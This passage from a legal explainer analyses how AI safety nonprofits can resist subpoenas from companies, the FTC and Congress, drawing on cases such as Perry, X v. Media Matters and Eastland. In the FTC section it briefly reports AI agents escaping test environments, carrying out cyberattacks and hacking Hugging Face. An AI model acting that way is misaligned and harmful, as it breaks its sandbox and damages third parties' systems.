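The company then has to decide whether to negotiate, give up or file a motion to compel. Rule 45 lets it file the motion "at any time", so a company that goes silent hasn't formally withdrawn its subpoena, although a judge is unlikely to welcome a motion filed after discovery has closed. The motion goes to the court for the place of compliance, which is normally within 100 miles of the group's home or office. A small nonprofit therefore doesn't usually have to litigate across the country, but the local judge will know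 little about the lawsuit. That judge can transfer the dispute to the court handling the case if the group agrees or the circumstances are exceptional. Some of OpenAI's critics might have welcomed a transfer, because the magistrate judge in California had already lost patience with the company's discovery requests.

A group that files a motion to quash should also ask the court to suspend the subpoena until it rules, because the motion may not do so by itself. In *Doe v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2025), the department had demanded that Meta identify the person behind anonymous Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta told the user that it would comply unless it received proof of a legal challenge within ten days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Meta to hand over nothing until it had ruled on the user's motion. The demand came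 from the government, but the judge relied on the courts' general power to pause subpoenas under Rule 45, so an AI safety group could make the same request if a company subpoenaed its email provider or the service that processes its donations.

### Relevance, proportion and burden

Parties to a federal lawsuit can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Under Rule 26, courts judge proportionality by the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and existing access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

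Whether a litigant funded a group is a fairly narrow question under this test. If Musk had paid a nonprofit to attack OpenAI, the payment would have supported OpenAI's allegation that he was running a campaign against it. The nonprofit's lobbying plans and its conversations with former OpenAI employees would exist whether or not he had paid, and a jury could learn nothing about him from them alone. OpenAI could argue that such documents might reveal coordination with Musk, but it had requested evidence of that coordination separately and didn't need the rest.

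A group can also argue that the company should first seek the records from its opponent in the lawsuit. The former employees argued that Musk's Twitter advisers might hold texts and personal emails that Twitter lacked. Hughes called this speculation, held that it did not justify going to outsiders first, and quashed the subpoenas to the advisers. But he accepted that a party may sometimes ask an outsider for duplicates, for example to check whether its opponent has handed over everything. OpenAI could therefore have justified some questions to nonprofits by first getting Musk's records of his donations and then pointing to a gap in them.

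The recipient has to prove that a subpoena is unduly burdensome, and a general complaint about the work is rarely enough. Troutman's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?*, another law firm's guide, recommends detailed calculations of cost and time, backed by sworn statements from people who know the files. For example, if a search for messages about a bill turns up 20,000 results and a lawyer charging $300 an hour can review 50 an hour, the review would take 400 hours and cost $120,000. A judge can compare that with whatever the company hopes to learn. Troutman also suggests offering a compromise, such as searching two people's mailboxes for one year.

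A lawyer who issues a subpoena must take reasonable steps to limit the burden on the recipient, according to the rule in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012). If the lawyer doesn't, the court must impose a sanction, which can include the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. Amendments in 2013 renumbered this part of the rule but kept the duty. The duty gives a small group something to bargain with, especially if the company has asked for "all documents" on a subject and then refused to discuss narrowing the request.

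### The associational privilege

The associational privilege protects a group's members, donors and internal communications when disclosure would deter people from taking part. It goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1958. Alabama was trying to expel the civil rights organisation and obtained a court order for its records, including the names and addresses of all its members in the state. The NAACP handed over most of the records but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and a state judge fined it $100,000. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. The justices unanimously threw out the fine, reasoning that exposing people's membership can restrain their freedom to associate as effectively as a direct ban. They also saw no substantial connection between the names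 and Alabama's stated question of whether the NAACP had broken the state's rules on out-of-state corporations.

In that case a state wanted the list. When a company wants such a list in a private lawsuit, a judge still enforces the demand, and several federal appeals courts have accepted that the First Amendment limits what the judge can order. The most useful precedent for AI safety groups is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California.

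Two same-sex couples challenged Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The measure's official sponsors joined the lawsuit to defend it. The couples asked them for the campaign's internal messages about strategy and advertising, hoping to show that the measure's real purpose was improper. The sponsors agreed to hand over what the campaign had sent to voters but claimed privilege for the rest. The trial judge read a sample in private and thought the privilege gave the messages little protection, if any. The Ninth Circuit reversed the orders to disclose them.

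Judge Fisher's opinion used a two-step test. First, the group must show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, drive away members or discourage new ones, or otherwise deter people from associating. The Proposition 8 sponsors offered sworn statements from people in the campaign, who said they would communicate differently or be less willing to take part if courts could expose their private messages. The judges found that these statements lacked detail but were sufficient, because it seemed obvious to them that people speak less freely about politics when an opponent may later read what they said.

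The burden then moves to the side demanding the documents. It must show that the information is highly relevant (a stricter standard than ordinary relevance), that it drafted its request carefully to avoid unnecessary intrusion, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. The couples failed to show this because the campaign's public advertising was better evidence of what voters had been thinking than messages the voters never saw.

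The court limited its holding in *Perry* to private, internal communications among the core group of people who developed the campaign's strategy and messaging, and only to communications about that work. It did not protect what the campaign had sent to voters. It left the trial judge to decide who belonged to the core group, and it did not decide whether communications with people outside it, such as volunteers or friends, were protected. A group can still claim privilege for other kinds of documents, but it would have to pass the two-step test and could not rely on the result in *Perry* alone.

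A few weeks later, Proposition 8's opponents needed the same protection when its supporters sought internal documents from groups that had campaigned against it, including Equality California and a campaign run by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Like OpenAI's critics, these groups were not parties to the lawsuit. In April 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeal against the disclosure orders but explained that a core group can span more than one organisation. The ACLU of Northern California saw this as an important victory for coalitions, then turned over some documents so the case could proceed. AI safety groups often lobby together, so this clarification could matter to them as much as the original ruling, although it came in a dismissal order and had less argument behind it.

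### X Corp. v. Media Matters

In November 2023 the nonprofit Media Matters published an article saying that X had placed well-known brands' advertisements next to antisemitic and other extreme posts. Many of the advertisers left. X sued Media Matters in Texas for interfering with its contracts and disparaging its business. It demanded the identity, place of residence and contributions of every donor to the group, information on all its attempts to raise money, and its communications with donors about X or Musk.

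Judge Reed O'Connor recognised in May 2024 that the First Amendment might protect some of the requested material. He postponed a decision on the donor requests and told Media Matters to identify the documents and list them in a privilege log by 14 June. Media Matters did not search separately for two of the four requests, saying they largely overlapped with the other two. In September O'Connor held that Media Matters had given up its privilege by not searching for the documents or logging them, and ordered it to produce all of them.

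The Fifth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024) put that order on hold in October. The judges doubted that X needed the identity of every donor, "big or small", to prove its case, and saw no reason for it to have their home addresses. They also counted possible harassment of donors as part of the burden, noting that Musk had publicly promised to pursue "anyone funding that organization". Both sides had agreed to a protective order, which would have let the court enforce limits on who could see the list, but O'Connor had declined to issue one. The judges thought his refusal made the group's fears more reasonable.

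The panel did agree with X that messages with donors about X or Musk could be relevant, though it saw no apparent reason for them to identify every donor. It did not decide the constitutional question. It noted that the strict test for forced donor disclosure applies to action by the state, while X was a private company using a court's discovery process, but that *Perry* had applied the privilege between private parties. The judges also found it "puzzling" that Media Matters had defied O'Connor, since a log would have let it keep the documents while the court considered its claim.

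A new panel heard the full appeal on 18 February 2025. Judge James Graves was the only member who had also sat on the first panel. Gregg Costa, for Media Matters, asked what a $50 donation made three years earlier could have to do with two articles from November 2023. Judd Stone, for X, argued that a lot of money from donors with "an axe to grind" against Musk would help explain to a jury why the group had lied. He also said that only X's lawyers would see the donor list unless the court allowed wider access, according to Courthouse News' *Fifth Circuit considers Musk's pursuit of nonprofit donor list* (2025). Graves called it "draconian" to take away a constitutional right as a penalty for mishandling discovery. In a brief supporting Media Matters, the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters* (2024) argued that the requests failed even the ordinary discovery rules, and that judges should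 apply those rules strictly when free speech is involved. The panel could decide the appeal on that ground and again not address the privilege.

The appeals court has not ruled on the donors. The same three judges have twice told O'Connor to reconsider whether the case belongs in California. After the first time, he again kept it in Texas, Koenig (2025) reported that September in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*. In August 2026, the judges replaced their first opinion with a new one, ordered another analysis and suspended the donor appeal until O'Connor has finished (Graves, 2026, *In re Media Matters for America*). X therefore still seems to be without the list, almost two years after the first ruling. If the case moves, later disputes over privilege will probably come under *Perry*, which would be much better for Media Matters.

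In April 2026 a judge in Texas ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X had complained a year earlier that Media Matters was relying on "boilerplate objections" to withhold the names, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*.

### Three requests, one nonprofit

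Suppose a nonprofit in California has four employees and 300 donors. It campaigned for SB 53, filed nothing in Musk's lawsuit and has never received money from him. It receives three requests like OpenAI's and objects in time, and OpenAI files a motion to compel. The outcomes below are guesses about what a federal judge in California would do.

OpenAI first asks for all documents about direct or indirect funding from Musk or his companies. The nonprofit could object that OpenAI's counterclaims never mention payments to nonprofits and that OpenAI should ask Musk first. Those are decent arguments, but a judge might well think the request relevant to the alleged campaign of harassment. The request is also easy to answer, since someone can check 300 donors against a short list of names in an afternoon. The privilege adds little, because the nonprofit has no Musk donation to conceal. The nonprofit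 would probably do best to answer that it has no such documents, while keeping its other objections.

The second request is for every donor, with dates and amounts. OpenAI's best argument is still that Musk could have hidden behind an intermediary. But the Fifth Circuit doubted that X needed such a list even from Media Matters, which X was accusing of deliberate lies, and the case for getting one from a nonprofit that isn't a party to the lawsuit is weaker. Exporting the list might take only minutes, so the nonprofit would have to base its burden argument on the harm to donors, as the Fifth Circuit did.

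The nonprofit could also claim the privilege. OpenAI has made no threat like Musk's against anyone's donors, so the nonprofit would want sworn statements from a few of its own donors, perhaps anonymised, explaining why they would stop giving if their names were disclosed. A donor who works at an AI company, or hopes to, could explain this quite convincingly. OpenAI would then have to show that the 300 names were highly relevant and that it couldn't trace Musk's money by seeking the information from Musk himself. The judge would probably refuse the request, or at most let OpenAI's outside lawyers see gifts above a certain size.

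The third request, for everything about SB 53, would take the most work to answer. None of the claims in the lawsuit depends on the bill, so the nonprofit's best argument is that the request is irrelevant. Its second-best argument is that searching four people's emails and texts would cost too much, which it could support with a calculation like the $120,000 one above. If any messages concern coordination with Musk over the bill, the judge could order a search for those alone.

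If the judge found the whole request relevant, the privilege would cover only part of it. Staff emails about how to win votes for the bill look like the messages in *Perry*, but that case concerned a ballot measure, so a judge would have to extend it to lobbying. Messages with allied groups could qualify under the April 2010 order if the people involved planned the campaign together. Emails to a senator's aide probably fall outside the core group. So do messages from an OpenAI employee who contacted the nonprofit in confidence, even though these may be the most dangerous to release. To protect the employee's messages, the nonprofit would have to show separately that exposing one such person would stop others from coming forward. It could also ask the judge to let it black out names.

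### What a successful refusal costs

The privilege is qualified, so a company with a strong enough need can overcome it. If the nonprofit in the example had secretly taken Musk's money and exchanged messages with his lawyers about how to damage OpenAI, a judge would probably order it to produce those messages, because they would be highly relevant and hard to get elsewhere. A group can also lose the privilege through carelessness, as O'Connor's ruling shows. Compiling a log of several thousand documents also takes a lot of work.

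A group that takes a side in the lawsuit makes a subpoena harder to refuse. Troutman advises nonparties to show that they have no interest in the case, which is harder for a group that has filed a brief supporting one side. Filing the brief doesn't make the group a party, so it keeps Rule 45's protection against significant expense. The brief also doesn't make the group's donors relevant, but it does make questions about ties to that side easier to justify, as Kwon argued about Encode. A group that formally joins the case has to answer ordinary document requests from the other parties and can no longer claim the special consideration that courts give to outsiders. The sponsors of Proposition 8 had joined their case and still won on privilege, but only after an appeal.

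Fighting a subpoena is often expensive even when the group wins. A court may make the company pay for producing the documents, but the group generally still pays its own lawyers for arguing that it shouldn't have to produce them. Its main hope of recovering those fees is for the judge to find that the company broke its duty to avoid undue burden. Media Matters has said it has spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). That covers much more than the dispute over its donor list, because X is also suing it in Ireland and Singapore. A nonparty's bill should be far smaller, but a group with three employees might still find it cheaper to hand over documents it had a right to keep.

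## When can a group stop a demand from a government agency?

Encode refused OpenAI's requests in a letter and heard nothing more. Refusing by letter sometimes works with a federal agency too, but an agency can demand information without filing a lawsuit, and judges usually assume it is acting in good faith. The group does have one advantage against an agency, because the First Amendment binds the government directly, while judges disagree about how far it limits a private company. A group may therefore be able to stop an agency's demand altogether by showing that officials sent it to punish the group for something it published.

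### The FTC's 2026 probe and METR

On 30 September 2026 the New York Post reported that the FTC was investigating leading AI companies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation the same day, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson told CBS News that the agency had opened the investigation that summer to find out whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others had broken the FTC Act, which protects consumers and competition. The spokesperson would not name any other companies to CNBC.

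According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, a senior official who did not want to be named said the FTC planned to send formal demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR and to make executives testify. METR did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Reporters also described METR's role in different ways. The Milwaukee Sun grouped it with "top AI developers", although it is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests other organisations' models. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, wrote that the FTC was investigating the labs and "a prominent safety watchdog" over the dangers of their technology. A nonprofit has some defences as a suspect that it lacks as a witness, so METR's role matters legally.

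The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed the two demands but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The same person said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow later, but named none. METR would fit that description, and the wording suggests that the agency wants evidence about the companies from such groups.

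On 26 October a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies, whom the spokesperson did not identify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that the agency planned to send demands to more organisations. None of these reports says that METR had received a demand, so it may have had nothing to answer yet. But the FTC doesn't have to announce its demands, and METR could be negotiating one privately.

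### Why the FTC might want METR's records

The FTC has good consumer-protection reasons to be interested in METR. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported agents that escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks, and both have had METR independently investigate such incidents.

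The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, and it has sued some for failing to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data. Its lawyers would want to compare OpenAI's or Anthropic's marketing with the findings of outside investigators to decide whether the company had misled customers about safety. Investigators such as METR have less reason than the companies to describe an incident favorably. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that a developer should be liable for the harm if it instructs agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack. METR's notes on who gave which instructions could help determine whether a developer was responsible.

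METR's files may also cover companies that the FTC has not publicly subpoenaed. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of losing control of advanced models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, under agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped negotiate. A demand for all of METR's risk assessments would therefore include those covering Google DeepMind and Meta.

The main worry is that METR could lose access in the future. The companies cooperate with it under agreements they could decline to renew. If their lawyers come to expect that whatever METR sees will reach the FTC, the companies may show METR less or insist that its staff keep no copies. Their employees may also be less frank with METR's researchers. The public, and eventually the FTC, would then learn less about dangerous models.

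The FTC's need for METR's records is easy to overstate, because the FTC can get the companies' documents from the companies, as it is already trying to do. The material only METR has is mostly drafts, interview notes and internal arguments about what to conclude. An FTC lawyer could probably do without most of that if METR handed over its final findings and the evidence behind them.

The FTC Act also protects material once the agency has it. Journalists and competitors can't use a records request to get documents that the FTC collected through a demand, and the agency generally can't publish confidential material without the supplier's consent. But it can share the material with congressional committees, and with state attorneys general who promise to keep it confidential. Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC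 subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*), so METR's notes could also be useful to lawyers outside the FTC.

### From the demand to a court order

An FTC commissioner has to sign each civil investigative demand, and the FTC must already have authorised an investigation by resolution. The resolution can be very broad. The one attached to the demand sent to Media Matters lasted ten years and covered any law that the FTC enforces.

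The recipient's lawyers then talk to the agency's staff, who can narrow the requests or extend the deadline. The FTC's rules require this conversation before a recipient can petition the commissioners. It may be the most useful step for a small group, since staff interested in one incident may accept far fewer documents than the demand covers. Extensions can be long. The FTC sent a demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, on 20 May 2025, and NewsGuard filed its *Petition to Quash* on 16 January 2026.

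The commissioners who rule on a petition are judging their own agency's demand, and they normally publish the petition, so a group that files one usually can't keep the demand quiet. A petition can still help later. When Media Matters went to court, the judges gave it credit for having already asked the FTC to withdraw its demand.

If the commissioners say no and the recipient still won't comply, the FTC has to go to court, where judges usually enforce the demand. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, a court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the requests are not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. This test is much easier to meet than the one OpenAI would have faced under *Perry* to get Encode's strategy emails.

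Ferguson has warned companies against relying on delay. He told MLex (2026) that he would go to court to enforce a demand if he lacked enough evidence to sue, but would sue without waiting for a response if he already had enough. The threat to sue means little to a nonprofit that is only a witness, because the FTC does not plan to sue it and may not have the power to.

### Whether the FTC can reach a nonprofit

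Most AI safety groups are nonprofits, and the FTC has limited authority over them. The FTC Act lets the agency act against unfair or deceptive practices by "persons, partnerships, or corporations", but it defines a corporation as an organisation that does business for its own profit or its members' profit.

In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the FTC proceed against a nonprofit dental association because it gave its for-profit members substantial economic benefits, such as insurance and marketing. A charity that publishes safety research has no such members. The FTC might have jurisdiction over a body that AI companies set up to run their own safety standards, even if it were registered as a nonprofit.

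These limits mainly protect a nonprofit from being sued, and probably not from being questioned about someone else. The broad definition of "person" that governs the FTC's demands doesn't mention profit. If the FTC asked METR about OpenAI's conduct, it would be investigating a for-profit company, so METR's nonprofit status would seem irrelevant.

The argument that an agency lacks authority over nonprofits is stronger when the agency suspects the nonprofit itself. Media Matters' *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* argued that the FTC had no authority to bring an enforcement action against nonprofits like it. The commissioners denied the petition in July 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Media Matters made the same argument in its lawsuit, but the courts ruled for it on First Amendment grounds and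 did not decide whether the FTC had that authority.

Courts are also reluctant to decide such questions early. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. enforced FTC demands against companies that said another agency had sole authority over them. The court said it would refuse only if the lack of jurisdiction was obvious. A judge might well let the FTC collect documents to find out whether a group is a nonprofit in the relevant sense.

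### Media Matters v. FTC

By late 2024, federal courts had blocked civil investigative demands that Missouri and Texas sent to Media Matters, finding that they were probably retaliation. The demands followed Media Matters' 2023 article about advertisements on X. After Musk threatened to sue, Stephen Miller, now the White House deputy chief of staff, posted that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied within hours that his team was looking into the matter, and Texas's announced an investigation the next day.

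The FTC's demand arrived on 20 May 2025. It was 16 pages long and had 20 categories. The D.C. Circuit listed some that go well beyond the studies and budgets described earlier:

- every document Media Matters had produced or received in its litigation with X over advertiser boycotts
- its methods for evaluating news and sources
- everything it had on 13 other organisations that track or rate websites for things like misinformation, and all its communications with anyone connected to them.

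The agency left out the required statement of what conduct it was investigating and which law that conduct might have broken. It added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

On 15 August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand while the case went on. The FTC appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the injunction during the appeal. On 23 October the court refused by two votes to one.

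The FTC first argued that Media Matters had sued too early. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, recipients of the agency's demands normally have to wait to challenge them until the agency goes to court. Judges Patricia Millett and Robert Wilkins held that this rule probably didn't apply, because Media Matters had shown that the demand was already harming its speech. Its staff had sworn that some former collaborators had stopped communicating with it, that fewer groups invited it to join campaigns, and that it had held back from reporting on the FTC's conditions for a merger of two advertising companies. The FTC called these injuries self-inflicted. The judges answered that Media Matters had reasonably avoided creating material it might have to hand over, as their court had already said about the Texas demand.

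The other argument was about motive. To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that the First Amendment protected its article, that the demand would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the FTC made the demand because of the article. At that stage, the FTC disputed only the third point.

No document or witness showed directly that the article was the reason, so the majority relied on circumstantial evidence. The demand followed almost two years of lawsuits and investigations over the same article. It covered how Media Matters did its journalism and lacked the explanation the law required. While seeking the chairmanship, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He had also said that "progressives" "fighting disinformation" would not give up because of an election. He then hired three senior staff members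 who had criticised Media Matters by name, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, thought this fell far short of proving retaliation. Ferguson had never mentioned Media Matters in the interview or memo that the majority quoted, and the article had never mentioned the FTC. The agency had sent 17 demands in an investigation of whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott some media outlets, and Media Matters was one of many recipients. Walker thought Ferguson was a public official doing what he had promised to do. He compared him with Lina Khan, the previous chair, who had criticised Facebook, Amazon and other companies by name many times before the FTC sued some of them. Walker considered the insults from people without authority over the demand irrelevant.

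Walker's point about the wider investigation has held up fairly well. The FTC later sued the advertising groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, according to *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026). But an agency can use a real investigation to punish someone, and the majority noted that the FTC had not shown that its 16 other demands were as sweeping. Walker also did little to explain why an antitrust inquiry needed to know how Media Matters evaluates its sources.

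The majority limited its ruling, calling the facts "presumably unique" and warning that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial. The FTC could still have won by showing that it would have sent the same demand anyway.

The FTC moved to drop both its appeal and the demand after a difficult hearing before the appeals court in April 2026, and the case never went to trial. Media Matters (2026) announced a settlement on 4 May. According to the announcement, the FTC agreed never to reissue the demand or send a substantially similar one, stated in writing that Media Matters was not a target of any investigation, and accepted that any similar future litigation would take place in Washington.

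Media Matters called the settlement a "complete and total victory" and a roadmap for other nonprofits. It is a very good result for Media Matters, but it binds the FTC only in its dealings with that group. It also ended the case before the appeals court could rule on the injunction, which may be why the FTC settled. For other groups, the stronger precedent is the court's May 2025 decision about the Texas demand, which was a full ruling. Since the FTC is based in Washington, a group from California could sue there and rely on that decision.

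### First Choice v. Davenport

On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, a case about New Jersey's demand for a religious nonprofit's donor details. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice in 2023 while investigating whether the group had misled donors and clients about its services.

The lower federal courts threw out First Choice's lawsuit over a New Jersey subpoena as premature. New Jersey argued that the subpoena could not hurt anyone until a state court ordered First Choice to comply, which had not happened. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the likely loss of donors was a real injury, which gave First Choice standing, the right to sue in federal court. The reasoning goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama*. Governments often make New Jersey's argument against early lawsuits, and the FTC made a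 version of it against Media Matters.

The justices did not rule on whether the subpoena was lawful, so First Choice still had to persuade a lower court that the state's reasons were too weak to justify exposing its donors. A state could have a good reason to ask for donors' names. If a charity had lied to donors about how it would spend their money, for example, investigators would want to talk to them.

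The decision may also help less against the FTC than against a state. In the Media Matters case, the FTC argued that Congress had set up its own procedure for challenging the agency's demands, and that courts had to wait for that procedure to run. The D.C. Circuit thought this argument would probably fail where a demand was already suppressing speech, but the Supreme Court had no reason to address it, since it is separate from whether a group has suffered an injury.

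The ruling would help METR most if the FTC asked for the names of its donors or of confidential sources inside AI companies. If the FTC asked only for METR's technical findings about the Hugging Face hack, METR would have to explain why answering would drive anyone away. An AI company might give METR less access, but that looks more like damage to a working arrangement than like discouraging supporters, which is what First Choice complained about.

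### Whether METR could show retaliation

METR could easily meet the first part of the retaliation test, because the First Amendment protects published research about AI risks. A sweeping demand could also meet the second part, since it might plausibly make a small nonprofit more cautious. As in the Media Matters case, the dispute would be about the agency's reason for the demand.

METR seems to have very little of the evidence that helped Media Matters. No reported remark by Ferguson or his staff attacks METR, and it has no known history of lawsuits or state investigations over a particular publication. Nobody is known to have publicly promised to go after METR and its funders, as Musk did with Media Matters. The FTC also has an obvious innocent reason for asking, because the companies under investigation hired or invited METR to look into the same incidents. If METR received one of several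 similar demands, that would further support the agency's explanation.

A lawyer for METR could point to some background hostility. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for having close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded a lot of AI safety work. President Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax. But general scepticism about AI risk is much weaker evidence than the remarks by people outside the FTC that the D.C. Circuit's majority counted, because those people had named Media Matters and some had links to Ferguson. That scepticism is also hard to reconcile with an investigation that treats AI incidents as serious enough to make executives testify.

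METR would have a stronger case if the FTC failed to say what conduct it was investigating, or asked for information about donors, editorial decisions and conversations with lawmakers that had no clear connection to the incidents. It would also help if the agency had left out other evaluators that did the same work. Media Matters made a similar argument, saying that the FTC had chosen not to investigate others who behaved similarly, according to MediaPost's *Media Matters Presses Bid To Halt FTC Probe*. Otherwise, METR would probably do better to negotiate. It could offer its final findings, ask to black out the names of company employees, and notify the companies so that they can defend their own secrets.

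An advocacy group might have a better retaliation argument than an evaluator, because the FTC would have less need of its files. But if the FTC suspected competitors of colluding illegally, it could ask nonprofits that had called for a slowdown what they had discussed with the companies. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reports that Ferguson has said the easiest way for incumbents to escape competition is to get Washington to "build a wall and a moat" around their technologies. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have floated a coordinated slowdown across the industry.

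An FTC antitrust inquiry into an AI safety group is hypothetical, but it would look much like the one into advertiser boycotts. The agency would have a plausible antitrust theory, and the group would have spent years publicly arguing for the thing under investigation. Under the Media Matters rulings, the group could point to hostile remarks by officials, the unexplained breadth of the demand or its unusual timing as evidence of retaliation. If the FTC asked politely for a few relevant emails and explained why it wanted them, the group would probably have to hand them over.

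## What can Congress demand, and can a court stop it?

Media Matters beat the FTC because judges thought the agency was probably punishing it for an article. A claim of retaliation is nearly useless against a congressional committee, because a judge usually won't consider a committee's subpoena until the recipient has refused to obey it, and won't examine the members' motives. Groups have still kept files from Congress, mostly by bargaining, complaining in public and waiting. No committee is publicly known to have subpoenaed an AI safety group, although members of Congress have written several letters about such groups or their work.

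### Why judges stay out

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. Courts also apply the clause to other legislative work, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to congressional subpoenas.

The United States Servicemen's Fund was a nonprofit that opposed the Vietnam War, ran coffeehouses near military bases and helped soldiers publish underground newspapers. In May 1970 Senator James Eastland, who chaired a subcommittee on internal security, subpoenaed its bank. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Servicemen's Fund v. Eastland*, the bank had a week to produce "any and all records" of the Fund's accounts. The Fund sued, arguing that these records would expose its supporters just as a membership list would. The appeals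 court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed.

Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress can't legislate without information, so issuing a subpoena is part of legislating. If the inquiry concerns something Congress could pass a law about, the clause absolutely bars courts from interfering. Unlike the Ninth Circuit in the Proposition 8 case, the justices therefore did not weigh the Fund's rights against the subcommittee's needs. They held that merely alleging a First Amendment violation did not entitle a court to interfere. They also refused to examine the senators' motives, so evidence like Media Matters' would not help against a congressional subpoena.

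Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but worried about groups whose records someone else holds, since they can't protect themselves by refusing to comply. A nonprofit can sue to stop its bank from complying, but would probably lose once the committee had shown a legislative purpose. *A New Rule on Obtaining Membership Information* (Nagy, 2015) points out that, as a result, the First Amendment may protect a group better against state legislators than against Congress, even though the amendment names Congress.

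A committee would have little trouble finding a legislative purpose for questioning an AI safety group. Congress can pass laws about AI, lobbying and charities' tax exemptions, and a group that campaigns for AI regulation is relevant to all three. A committee must also stay within its jurisdiction, but several could plausibly claim this subject.

### Refusing and risking contempt

A group that refuses a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt, but only after the committee and then the full House or Senate vote for it. A conviction can mean up to a year in jail. In theory Congress can still detain someone on its own authority, but it last did so in 1935, according to ICNL (2025), an organisation that studies nonprofit law.

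The recipient can raise the First Amendment once Congress sues or the Justice Department prosecutes, but the precedent is not encouraging. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court weighed a college instructor's interests against a House committee's and upheld his conviction for refusing to tell the committee whether he was a Communist. The director of an AI safety group who refused a subpoena would take a similar risk, possibly over documents that would prove harmless.

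### The 2016 subpoenas over Exxon

In 2016 the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts were investigating whether ExxonMobil had misled people about climate change. Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, wanted to know how environmental groups had encouraged the investigations. For months he sent the groups letters asking them to cooperate voluntarily, and they declined, citing the First Amendment.

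Some of the groups had meanwhile told House Democrats about their meetings with state attorneys general. Smith wrote to their lawyers that the groups seemed to have "no First Amendment concerns" about informing the Progressive Caucus, according to E&E News' *Smith threatens to subpoena AGs, green groups*. That was a good debating point, but it doesn't show that the groups had nothing to protect, because telling allies about the meetings didn't mean agreeing to open their correspondence to an opponent.

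On 13 July Smith subpoenaed both attorneys general and eight organisations, including Greenpeace, the Union of Concerned Scientists and two Rockefeller foundations that fund climate work. Gretchen Goldman (2016) of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote the same day, in *House Science Committee Chairman Lamar Smith Defends ExxonMobil*, that he wanted the groups' correspondence with one another as well as with the attorneys general. Smith told the House Science Committee (2016) that he was acting because the state investigations might harm federally funded research.

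All the recipients refused to comply. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2016) objected in a letter that the subpoena interfered with a state investigation, an argument a nonprofit could not have made for itself. The nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation and compared them to McCarthyism, Common Dreams (2016) reported. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, had already written to Smith that he was leading the committee towards "a Constitutional crisis", according to the American Institute of Physics.

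According to The Washington Times (2016), Smith said the committee would consider "all tools at its disposal". In September he held a hearing on the committee's authority. Climate Science Watch's *25 and Still Counting* (2016) described the hearing as a step towards possible contempt charges against the groups. The House never voted to hold any of them in contempt, and that Congress ended in January 2017.

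The groups had some advantages that a single AI safety group might lack. They were well known, had lawyers, and refused together, with two state governments on their side. President Obama's Justice Department would have handled any prosecution that autumn and had little reason to want one. But Smith kept his chairmanship in the next Congress, so he could renew his demands.

### The demands on misinformation researchers

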